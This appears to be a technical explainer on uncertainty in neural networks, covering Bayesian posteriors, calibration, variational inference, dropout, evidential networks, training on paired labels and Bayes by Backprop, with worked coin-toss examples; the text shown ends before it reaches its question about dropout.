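# Bayesian uncertainty built into neural networks, and whether dropout approximates it

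## What does a network that outputs probabilities leave out?

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whereas an ordinary network keeps a single value for each. The distribution is meant to make predictions reflect how much data supports them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the idea to work by MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. The approach still takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed a shortcut, arguing that dropout, a routine way of adding noise during training, already performs approximate Bayesian inference. Judging that claim requires knowing what an ordinary network lacks, which is not obvious because most classifiers already output probabilities.

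### One setting of the weights

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A regression network outputs a number instead, which people usually interpret as the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the outcome.

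Both networks are then probability models p(y | x, w), for an outcome y given an input x and weights w. Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable, which are also the weights that minimise the log loss, −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w), summed over the training examples. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) explains that this is the cross-entropy loss when the output is a softmax, and that it reduces to squared error when the output is a Gaussian of fixed variance. The paper also shows that adding the common penalty on large weights is equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior on the weights and searching for the single most probable setting given the data. With or without the penalty, gradient descent ends at a single setting of the weights.

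A network's outputs can be justified as probabilities because the expected log loss is lowest only when the model recovers the true conditional distribution of the outcome, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, outcomes given a probability of 0.7 would occur 70% of the time. But real training sets are finite, and a large network can usually fit one almost perfectly with many different settings of its weights, which disagree on new inputs. Training returns only one of these settings, with no information about the others.

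### A coin with one weight

The omission is easiest to see in a model with one parameter. A coin with unknown probability p of heads lands heads in three of four tosses. The likelihood of the observed sequence is p³(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.75. A second coin lands heads in 300 of 400 tosses, and its likelihood also peaks at 0.75, so maximum likelihood gives the same estimate for both coins.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability given to each value of p before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). The uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1), and the update adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b.

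The first coin's posterior is Beta(4, 2), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. The second coin's is Beta(301, 101), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.02. The two give similar forecasts for the next toss, but the first leaves a probability of about 19% that the coin is biased towards tails, while the second leaves almost none. With a hundred times the data, the standard deviation is about eight times smaller. This is close to the tenfold reduction implied by the 1/√n rate, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as the best available for this problem.

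### Bayes' rule for a network

For a network with weights w and training data D the rule is the same:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Here p(w) is the prior, p(w | D) the posterior, and p(D), the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings. A prediction for a new input x then averages over every setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

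p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive, which Blundell and colleagues compare to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. When the data constrain the weights tightly, the networks with appreciable posterior probability agree and the average resembles any one of them, but the networks disagree and the average spreads out if many different weights fit the data.

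Both integrals have simple closed forms for the coin but not for a network, because a network's likelihood depends on the weights through many layers of nonlinear functions and doesn't yield a convenient posterior like the coin's Beta distribution. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible. A tiny network of 1,000 weights, with ten trial values for each, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and checking each one requires a pass through the whole training set. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can draw from the posterior without visiting every combination, but they need so much computation that they are used mostly as a reference for checking less demanding methods.

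### Far from the data

Gal and Ghahramani open with a sketch of what goes wrong when a classifier skips the average. In an idealised problem with one input and two classes, all the training data lie in a strip of the input axis. A solid line shows the fitted function that feeds the softmax. At a marked point well outside the strip, this function is large, and the softmax converts its value into a probability of 1 for class 1, although no training example is nearby. A shaded band around the line shows uncertainty about the function. Passing the whole band through the softmax gives a wide range of probabilities at the same point.

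In a hypothetical network with two classes, the softmax reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the logits. Suppose training on inputs between −1 and 1 yields z = 2x. The probability is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.999999998 at x = 10. Now suppose the data leave the slope uncertain, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. About one in six of the plausible slopes is then negative and favours the other class, and averaging over the slopes gives a probability of about 0.84 at x = 10. The average stays near 0.84 as x increases further, because the mean and spread of z grow together. Averaging therefore removes the extreme certainty in this example, but it does not bring the prediction back to one half.

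*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the result sketched above for networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. Scaling an input up moves it along a ray from the origin, and the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Within that region the logits change linearly with distance, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part. Dividing the logits by a constant only moves the effect further from the origin.

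It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. A distribution over weights can prevent overconfidence far from the data, but so can a change in architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to distance from stored points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence even with one fixed setting of the weights.

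### Two kinds of uncertainty

The coins are alike in their aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome that more data does not remove. However well one has measured a coin's bias, the next toss remains uncertain. The coins differ in their epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, here about the bias, and which more data can reduce. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped make these old terms standard in machine learning.

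The most common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a single toss ranges from 0 bits (the outcome is certain) to 1 bit (even odds). The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions, one for each weight setting, counts as aleatoric. The difference counts as epistemic and equals the mutual information between outcome and weights. This is how much one expects to learn about the weights from seeing the outcome. After four tosses, the first coin has a total of 0.92 bits, of which 0.81 are aleatoric and 0.11 epistemic. The second coin has 0.813 bits, of which all but 0.002 are aleatoric. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models.

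A network with one setting of the weights gives only one prediction to average, so the epistemic term is zero by construction, whatever the input and however little data there was. An ordinary softmax can represent uncertainty about the outcome, but not about the network itself.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use these two words for more than two quantities. They also point out that the "aleatoric" term, computed from finite data, is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and may be a poor one. If the first coin is in fact fair, for example, unlimited tosses would leave 1 bit of uncertainty, but after four tosses the formula gives 0.81 bits as irreducible and only 0.92 bits in total. The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Before any toss, with a uniform prior,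 the entropy method assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part, whereas under a measure based on degrees of plausibility, described in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the aleatoric part starts at zero and rises as the tosses accumulate.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is described. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features of the input can lower aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) discusses an extreme case, in which someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands better than chance. Uncertainty that had seemed purely random would then turn out to be ignorance of the mechanics. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention. It remains useful as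 long as the model and the available inputs stay fixed.

### Calibration

A separate question is whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out correct; of the claims given 70%, about 70% are true. To check this, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence (the largest softmax probability) and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model follows its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

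ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions. If 600 predictions average 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, and another 400 average 60% confidence and 62% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

Guo and colleagues used such measurements to argue that networks had become overconfident as they grew. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of a five-layer network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They attributed this to the log loss. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the log loss. To correct the overconfidence, they used temperature scaling,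 which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. It worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

The finding doesn't hold for some newer models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newest were both highly accurate and well calibrated. They also warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are consistently underconfident on data like their training data. The claim that neural networks are overconfident is therefore a poor general argument for Bayesian ones.

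Good calibration is not enough, because it is an average over a population of inputs. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half the days. Researchers therefore also report proper scoring rules, such as the log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), which reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. A temperature fitted on familiar inputs is also not guaranteed to calibrate the network on unfamiliar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish calibration methods, which correct the scale of the confidence, from uncertainty methods, which try to make confidence change with the state of knowledge.

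### Approximating the posterior

Since the exact posterior of a network is out of reach, most practical methods replace it with something simpler. Variational inference picks a family of manageable distributions q(w), for instance independent Gaussians over the weights, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ) dw

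It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, and is infinite if q puts probability where p has none.

The divergence from q to the posterior contains the unknown evidence p(D), so nobody can minimise it directly. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior and rearranging gives a way round:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO = (average of log p(D | w) over q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

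The left-hand side of the first line does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Both terms of the ELBO can be computed or estimated. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. *Variational Inference* (2016) explains that the first term rewards fit to the data and the second keeps q near the prior.

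The four-toss coin allows a check, since its evidence is exactly 1/20 and log(1/20) is −3.00.

| Choice of q for the coin's bias | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (the prior) | −4.00 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 0.95 | −2.55 | 0.60 | −3.15 |
| Beta(4, 2) (the exact posterior) | −2.63 | 0.36 | −3.00 |
| All probability on 0.75 | −2.25 | infinite | −infinity |

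The maximum-likelihood estimate in the last row fits the data best but has the worst possible ELBO, because a distribution concentrated at a single point has infinite KL divergence from any smooth prior.

In this direction, the divergence penalizes q heavily for covering settings that the posterior all but excludes, and only lightly for leaving out settings that the posterior supports. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) illustrates that when the posterior has two separate peaks and q can have only one, the best fit covers just one of the posterior's peaks. The approximation then understates the uncertainty, and the missing peak can't be detected from the fitted q.

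### Ordinary dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout for a different purpose in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They wanted to stop large networks from overfitting small training sets, which they attributed to hidden units (the intermediate elements between input and output) coming to depend on one another in ways that help only on the training data. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and adjusts the weights using the remaining units. This prevents any unit from depending on the presence of a particular other unit.

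At test time all units stay on, and their outgoing weights are halved to compensate for twice as many units being active. On MNIST, which has 10,000 handwritten test digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks had been 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, with a cap on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

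Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as a form of model averaging that takes little computation. A network with N hidden units contains 2ᴺ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and one pass through the full network approximates their combined prediction. They distinguished this from Bayesian averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, because dropout at 0.5 weights all the thinned networks equally. Gal and Ghahramani proposed the Bayesian interpretation four years later. In its original use, dropout returns a single softmax output at test time, with no measure of how much the thinned networks' predictions vary.

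### Where a network can hold its uncertainty

One way to represent epistemic uncertainty is in the network's output. For each input, the network would output the two parameters of a Beta distribution instead of one probability, so Beta(4, 2) and Beta(301, 101) would be different answers. This needs only one pass, but the network has to learn how much uncertainty to express from ordinary labels, which record only what happened.

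A second option puts distributions inside the network, on its weights or on its activations, the values that its units compute. According to Blundell and colleagues, random hidden units express uncertainty about a particular observation, while random weights express uncertainty about which network is appropriate. Only random weights correspond directly to the posterior predictive integral. They require many more distributions, because a network can easily have a hundred times as many weights as hidden units, and giving each weight a mean and a standard deviation doubles the number of parameters.

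The uncertainty can also come from the training procedure, without changing the architecture. For example, it can come from the curvature of the loss around the solution or from the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starts. Dropout belongs partly to both categories, because its noise is added during training but acts on the units inside the network, and the Bayesian interpretation treats that noise as a distribution over the weights.

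## Can a network be trained to output its own uncertainty directly?

Regression networks have directly output estimates of the noise in an outcome since the 1990s. Training a network to directly output the uncertainty that comes from its lack of knowledge has proved harder.

### A mean and a variance

A regression network with one output assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The usual remedy is a second output, so that the network predicts both a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this the de facto standard and credit it to Nix and Weigend (1994). Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, up to a constant,

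L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The first term penalises large predicted variances, and the second penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network can learn how noisy the outcome is without labels for the noise.

The problem is the gradient with respect to the mean, which is (μ − y)/σ². Suppose the network's error and predicted standard deviation are both 0.4 at one point and both 0.01 at another. The gradients are 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 and 0.01/0.0001 = 100. The second point therefore has forty times more influence on the next update, even though its error is already forty times smaller.

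Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with very little noise (standard deviation 0.01). A network trained on squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian loss still missed part of it after ten million. The second network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to account for the errors. Once one stretch of the curve began to fit, the variance there shrank and the gradients grew, so the rest of the curve had less and less influence on training. The badly fitted region ended up with about as much influence as if training had sampled it a hundred times less often.

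Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ and treats this factor as a constant when differentiating. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ²⁻²ᵝ. β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the gradient of squared error. At β = 0.5, which they recommend as a starting point, the two points in the example above have equal gradients of 1.

On two simulated tasks of predicting how an object will move, β = 0.5 cut the error by about two thirds on one and about 40% on the other, compared with the original loss. In the simpler task, the examples to which the original loss gave little weight were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions. The correction has drawbacks in some settings. In estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the error slightly but also worsened the log-likelihood. Other proposals replace the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed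 Student's t-distribution or place a prior on the variance. These generally reached better likelihoods than β-NLL but were mostly less accurate, so the choice depends on whether the mean or the spread matters more.

Small datasets can also cause the predicted variance to collapse towards zero around points that the network has memorised. Bayer, Osendorfer and colleagues (2013), in *Training Neural Networks with Implicit Variance*, trained several networks on 50 points from a curve with varying noise. The mean-and-variance network had a somewhat lower squared error than a plain network (3.87 against 4.24). But its log loss was far worse, at 9.7 against 2.3 for the plain network with one constant variance estimated afterwards.

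### Several possible answers

A single Gaussian also fails when the outcome has separate plausible values. A robot arm can often reach a point with its elbow up or its elbow down, and the average of the two positions may not reach it at all. Mixture density networks, which Bishop introduced in 1994, output the parameters of several Gaussians at once:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ πⱼ(x) N(y; μⱼ(x), σⱼ²(x))

Here πⱼ(x) is the probability of the j-th Gaussian, and training again minimises the negative log-likelihood. A network with two Gaussians can place one on each elbow position. The mean-and-variance network is the special case with one Gaussian.

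A mixture, however flexible, describes the spread of outcomes, not how much is known about them. If one input has five measurements and another has 5,000, with the same average and spread, the same μ and σ² minimise the loss at both, as with the two coins in the previous section. Away from the data, no labels constrain σ², so its value is an extrapolation. The predicted variance is also not a clean measure of noise. In the sine example, it included error from the network's failure to fit the curve.

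### A distribution over probabilities

A classifier can express ignorance in its output by predicting a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the class probabilities. The standard choice is the Dirichlet, which generalises the coin's Beta distribution to K classes. With parameters α₁, …, α_K, its density at a probability vector θ is proportional to the product of θₖ^(αₖ − 1) over all classes. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the α's, and a larger S concentrates the distribution more around that mean.

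In evidential deep learning (Sensoy and colleagues, 2018), the network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class, and adding one to each gives the α's. With no evidence for any class, every α is 1 and the Dirichlet is uniform. The loss has, in essence, the form

L₂(Q, y) = E[L₁(θ, y)] + λ KL(Q ‖ uniform)

where Q is the predicted Dirichlet, the average is over θ drawn from Q, and L₁ is the Brier score. The KL term is meant to stop the network from claiming more certainty than it has, and λ sets its strength. For a Dirichlet with means mₖ, the first term works out as

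Σₖ (mₖ − yₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (S + 1)

with yₖ equal to 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. The table below evaluates three possible outputs on an example whose label is class 1.

| Dirichlet parameters | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation for class 1 | Expected Brier score | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.833 | 0 |
| (7, 2, 1) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.182 | 1.43 |
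| (70, 20, 10) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 3.25 |

The last two outputs give the same forecast and differ only in how concentrated they are around it.

Prior networks (Malinin and Gales, 2018) also output a Dirichlet, but they learn to output high uncertainty from a second set of training inputs, drawn from outside the normal data, whose target is a flat distribution. Someone has to choose in advance what these unfamiliar inputs look like. For regression, Amini and colleagues (2020) trained a network to output four numbers that define a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

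### What single labels reward

The second sum in the formula for the expected Brier score does not depend on the label and shrinks as S grows, so without the KL term, raising S always lowers the loss, whichever class occurs and however little data there is. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved this for any convex loss L₁, which includes the Brier score and the log loss. The minimiser is always a distribution concentrated at a single point, whatever the sample size.

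With the KL term, the degree of certainty depends on λ. In the table, the loss is lower for (70, 20, 10) than for (7, 2, 1) if λ is below about 0.02, and higher if λ is above that. The threshold is the same whichever label occurs. Bengs and colleagues argue that a suitable loss should make the uncertainty decrease on average as the sample grows and vanish in the limit of unlimited data. They prove that the loss violates the first requirement if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large, though they acknowledge that their bounds may leave a range of values in between.

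A special case closes that gap. If L₁ is the log loss and every example carries its own KL term, the distribution that minimises the average loss on repeated tosses of one coin is exactly

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

where f is the observed fraction of heads. The number of tosses does not appear. With λ = 1, the coin that landed heads in three of four tosses and the coin that landed heads in 300 of 400 both give Beta(1.75, 1.25). With λ = 1/4 both give Beta(4, 2), which is the correct posterior for the first coin, and with λ = 1/400 both give Beta(301, 101), the correct posterior for the second. So the loss does produce the Bayesian answer, provided that somebody sets λ to one over the number of tosses. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall as the data grow and object that the uncertainty then comes from outside the learner.

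The objection is stronger for a network, because some inputs have more relevant training examples than others, and a single λ can't suit them all. Charpentier and colleagues proposed posterior networks in 2020 to address this. These networks derive a pseudo-count for each input from an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around it.

The simulations in the 2022 paper are weaker evidence than its theorems. They measure the entropy of the best second-order distribution for simulated coins, with λ between 0 and 10 and up to 100,000 tosses. For a fair coin and λ = 10, the entropy is 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses, 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. It falls by 1.66 bits with each tenfold increase in data, the same rate as for an ordinary posterior. A KL term added once for the whole dataset would produce this pattern, whereas one added for every example would leave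 the entropy roughly constant. The simulations therefore show that the reported uncertainty is sensitive to λ, but not that it fails to shrink with more data.

### How far the result reaches

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no better loss exists. They adapt the definition of a proper scoring rule. A second-order loss is proper if a learner whose belief is Q minimizes its expected loss by reporting Q, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

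The strict version is impossible for a simple reason. Suppose the learner believes Q and reports R. The expected loss is

Σᵧ p̄(y) L₂(R, y)

where p̄(y) is the average probability of label y under Q. Nothing else about Q enters the formula. One learner may be sure that a coin is fair, and another may consider every bias equally likely. Both have p̄(heads) = 0.5, so under any loss whatever, each possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss on single labels can then give both learners a strict reason to report what they believe.

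Under the paper's own, stronger theorem for classification, a loss that meets either of two conditions cannot be proper even in the weaker sense. The first condition is that the loss is nearly continuous and is lower exactly when the predicted distribution gives the observed label a higher average probability. The theorem seems too strong here, because with two classes the Brier score of the mean prediction meets this condition, yet no report has a lower expected score than an honest one. But that score ignores the spread of the distribution, so it gives no reason to report the spread honestly, and the practical conclusion still holds. The second condition covers losses that sometimes favour a flatter distribution over one that gives the observed label more probability, as losses with a strong KL term do. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions do not cover every possible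 loss.

They also conclude that learning at this level must be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the learner outputs. Their argument depends on scoring each prediction against one label at a time and finding the distribution that minimises the loss exactly. Actual networks share weights across inputs and rarely reach the exact minimum, so an evidential network may still output less evidence on unfamiliar inputs. That behaviour would come from the architecture and the course of training, since the loss on single labels doesn't require it.

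### Two labels for the same input

If one label reveals only the average probability, two independent labels for the same input reveal more. Consider a fair coin and a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. On a single toss both land heads half the time. On two tosses of the same coin they differ:

| Coin | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Heads again after a first head |
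|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unknown bias | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first toss of the other coin gives evidence about its bias, so it should change the forecast for the second toss, whereas the first toss of the fair coin should not.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers for every input and train the network, with the usual cross-entropy loss, to predict the first answer and then the second with the first in view. The title compares the network to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know it. The measure of ignorance about an answer y is

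V(y) = p(y) × [p(y given that the first answer was y) − p(y)]

For the coin of unknown bias, this is ½ × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, exactly the variance of a bias spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the fair coin, it is zero. A second human answer is necessary only during training. At prediction time, the network estimates the probability of its own candidate answer twice, once alone and once given that same answer as the first of the pair.

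Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, among inputs it fails to tell apart, its prediction equals the average of the true probabilities and its stated variance equals their actual variance. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of outcomes for the same input. This holds because a calibrated forecast for a pair equals the average, over the inputs in the group, of the product of the two true probabilities, and subtracting the product of the separate forecasts leaves the covariance.

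The result challenges the claim by Bengs and colleagues that suitable data cannot exist even in principle, but it does not contradict their analysis, which assumes single labels. They reason that each input has one fixed true probability, so there is no second-order distribution to sample from. Johnson and colleagues instead consider how the true probabilities vary across inputs that a network treats alike. This variation is a property of the population, and pairs of labels provide information about it. It is narrower than a Bayesian's degree of belief because it describes only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data.

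If the pair predictor is calibrated, the true probability is within √(V/b) of the prediction for at least a fraction 1 − b of inputs from that population. When V is 0.0001, at least 95% of inputs have a true probability within 0.045 of the prediction. For outcomes with two values, a held-out set of labelled pairs can also correct a miscalibrated model's intervals, without assuming anything about the form of the true probabilities. All of this requires the two answers to be independent. If the second annotator has seen the first one's label, their agreement will look like model uncertainty.

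### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine the variance of the unknown probability but not the whole second-order distribution. For example, the coin of unknown bias has the same mean and variance as a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.21 or 0.79. The outcomes of up to three tosses have the same probabilities for both coins, but four tosses all land heads 20.0% of the time for the first coin and 19.4% for the second. In general, k labels per input determine the first k moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ).

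This matters for the entropy-based split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because average entropy depends on the full distribution. That average is 0.72 bits for the coin of unknown bias and 0.74 bits for the two-valued coin, although their variances are the same. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends calibration to higher orders to get a split that comes with a proof. The coin example suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first two labels. They leave an ambiguity of only 0.02 bits, and detecting a difference of half a percentage point in the frequency of four heads would take many thousands of inputs with four labels each.

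### How the outputs compare in tests

Checking a second-order output requires knowing the true probabilities, which datasets seldom provide. CIFAR-10H approximates them with labels from more than 50 people for each of 10,000 small images. Johnson and colleagues pretrained their networks on a related set with three labels per image, used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and validation, and tested on the other half. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. The researchers trained the other methods on the same pairs of labels, but as separate examples. In the harder version of the task, they added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

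| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance (harder version) | Actual squared error (harder version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Trained on pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Trained on pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

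The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its predicted variance stayed the same. The variance predicted by networks trained on pairs closely followed the change in error. An epinet, a small added network that researchers judge by its joint predictions as well, also underestimated its error on both versions of the task.

The evidential network had the largest gap, with an actual error about eight times its stated error. This was partly because it fitted the data badly, with an accuracy of 88.5% against 93 to 95% for the others. In a separate test on a one-dimensional curve, it overstated its uncertainty in a region where it fitted well. One implementation on one image dataset can't show how evidential methods perform in general, but errors in both directions are what one would expect if the loss leaves the scale of the uncertainty undetermined.

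Networks trained on pairs sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible for a calibrated model, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them. They also tested the method on text by training a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. The model may give a statement a low probability because it doesn't know the digit or merely because there are many ways to phrase the answer. To separate the two cases, the researchers divided the statement's probability by the probability the model gives it after seeing the same statement as a first answer. If the probability is 0.1 both times, the ratio is 1, and the probability is low only because the answer can be phrased in many ways. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and under the theory up to 75% of such statements could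 be false.

The observed rate of false statements was usually just below this bound, and filtering by the ratio worked at least as well as the alternatives tested. A calibrated model's ratio never exceeds 1, but some statements had higher ratios, including a few malformed ones with ratios of 10,000 or more.

### Where evidential methods stand

Evidential outputs remain in use partly because they take little computation. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg group together evidential, prior and posterior networks, methods that need only a single network and a single pass. They rate the group medium to high at detecting unfamiliar inputs and medium at calibration. The high rating applies when training includes unfamiliar examples or the method models the density of the data. The ratings rely mainly on the 2020 paper that introduced posterior networks, so the evidence comes largely from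 researchers proposing one of the rated methods.

The survey's criticisms agree with the theory. According to the survey, the methods are sensitive to the regulariser, which is the role of λ above, and the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate. Without a density model or exposure to unfamiliar examples, the methods are also overconfident far from the data. Yoon and Kim (2025) replaced the Dirichlet with a more flexible family, which can represent more shapes of belief, but single labels still provide information only about the distribution's mean.

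Evidential scores may still work as a ranking. An evidential network may well assign less evidence to a strange image than to a familiar one, which is enough to flag the strange image for a human. But an output of (7, 2, 1) doesn't necessarily represent as much evidence as a handful of real observations, because a different λ could have produced (70, 20, 10) from the same data.

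## How can weights and activations carry probability distributions?

In an evidential network, the choice of λ determines how certain the network's predictions are. With a distribution over the weights, Bayes' rule determines how quickly the uncertainty shrinks, because each training example contributes one likelihood factor and the prior enters only once. Someone still has to choose the prior, and the posterior is too complex to compute exactly. Ways to approximate it include drawing random weights during training and calculating how means and variances pass from layer to layer.

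### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues give every weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treat the weights as independent (the mean-field approximation). Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, keeps σ positive by training an unrestricted number ρ and computing σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

Training maximises the ELBO, which contains an average over random weights. Reparameterisation makes this average easy to differentiate by separating the randomness from the parameters:

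w = μ + σε, where ε comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1

Once ε is fixed, w is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw an ε for every weight and compute w.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
3. Backpropagate to get g, the gradient of f with respect to w.
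4. Move μ against the gradient g + ∂f/∂μ, and ρ against gε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.

The costly part, g, comes from the usual backward pass and serves both updates.

Suppose a model has a single weight, whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the weight is observed once, as y = 1, with noise variance 1. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Starting from μ = 0 and σ = 1, a draw of ε = 1 gives gradients of 1 for μ and 0 for σ, while ε = −1 gives −3 and 2. The averages, −1 and 1, happen to equal the exact gradients here, so training raises μ and lowers σ. The exact gradients are zero at the posterior's mean and variance, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5.

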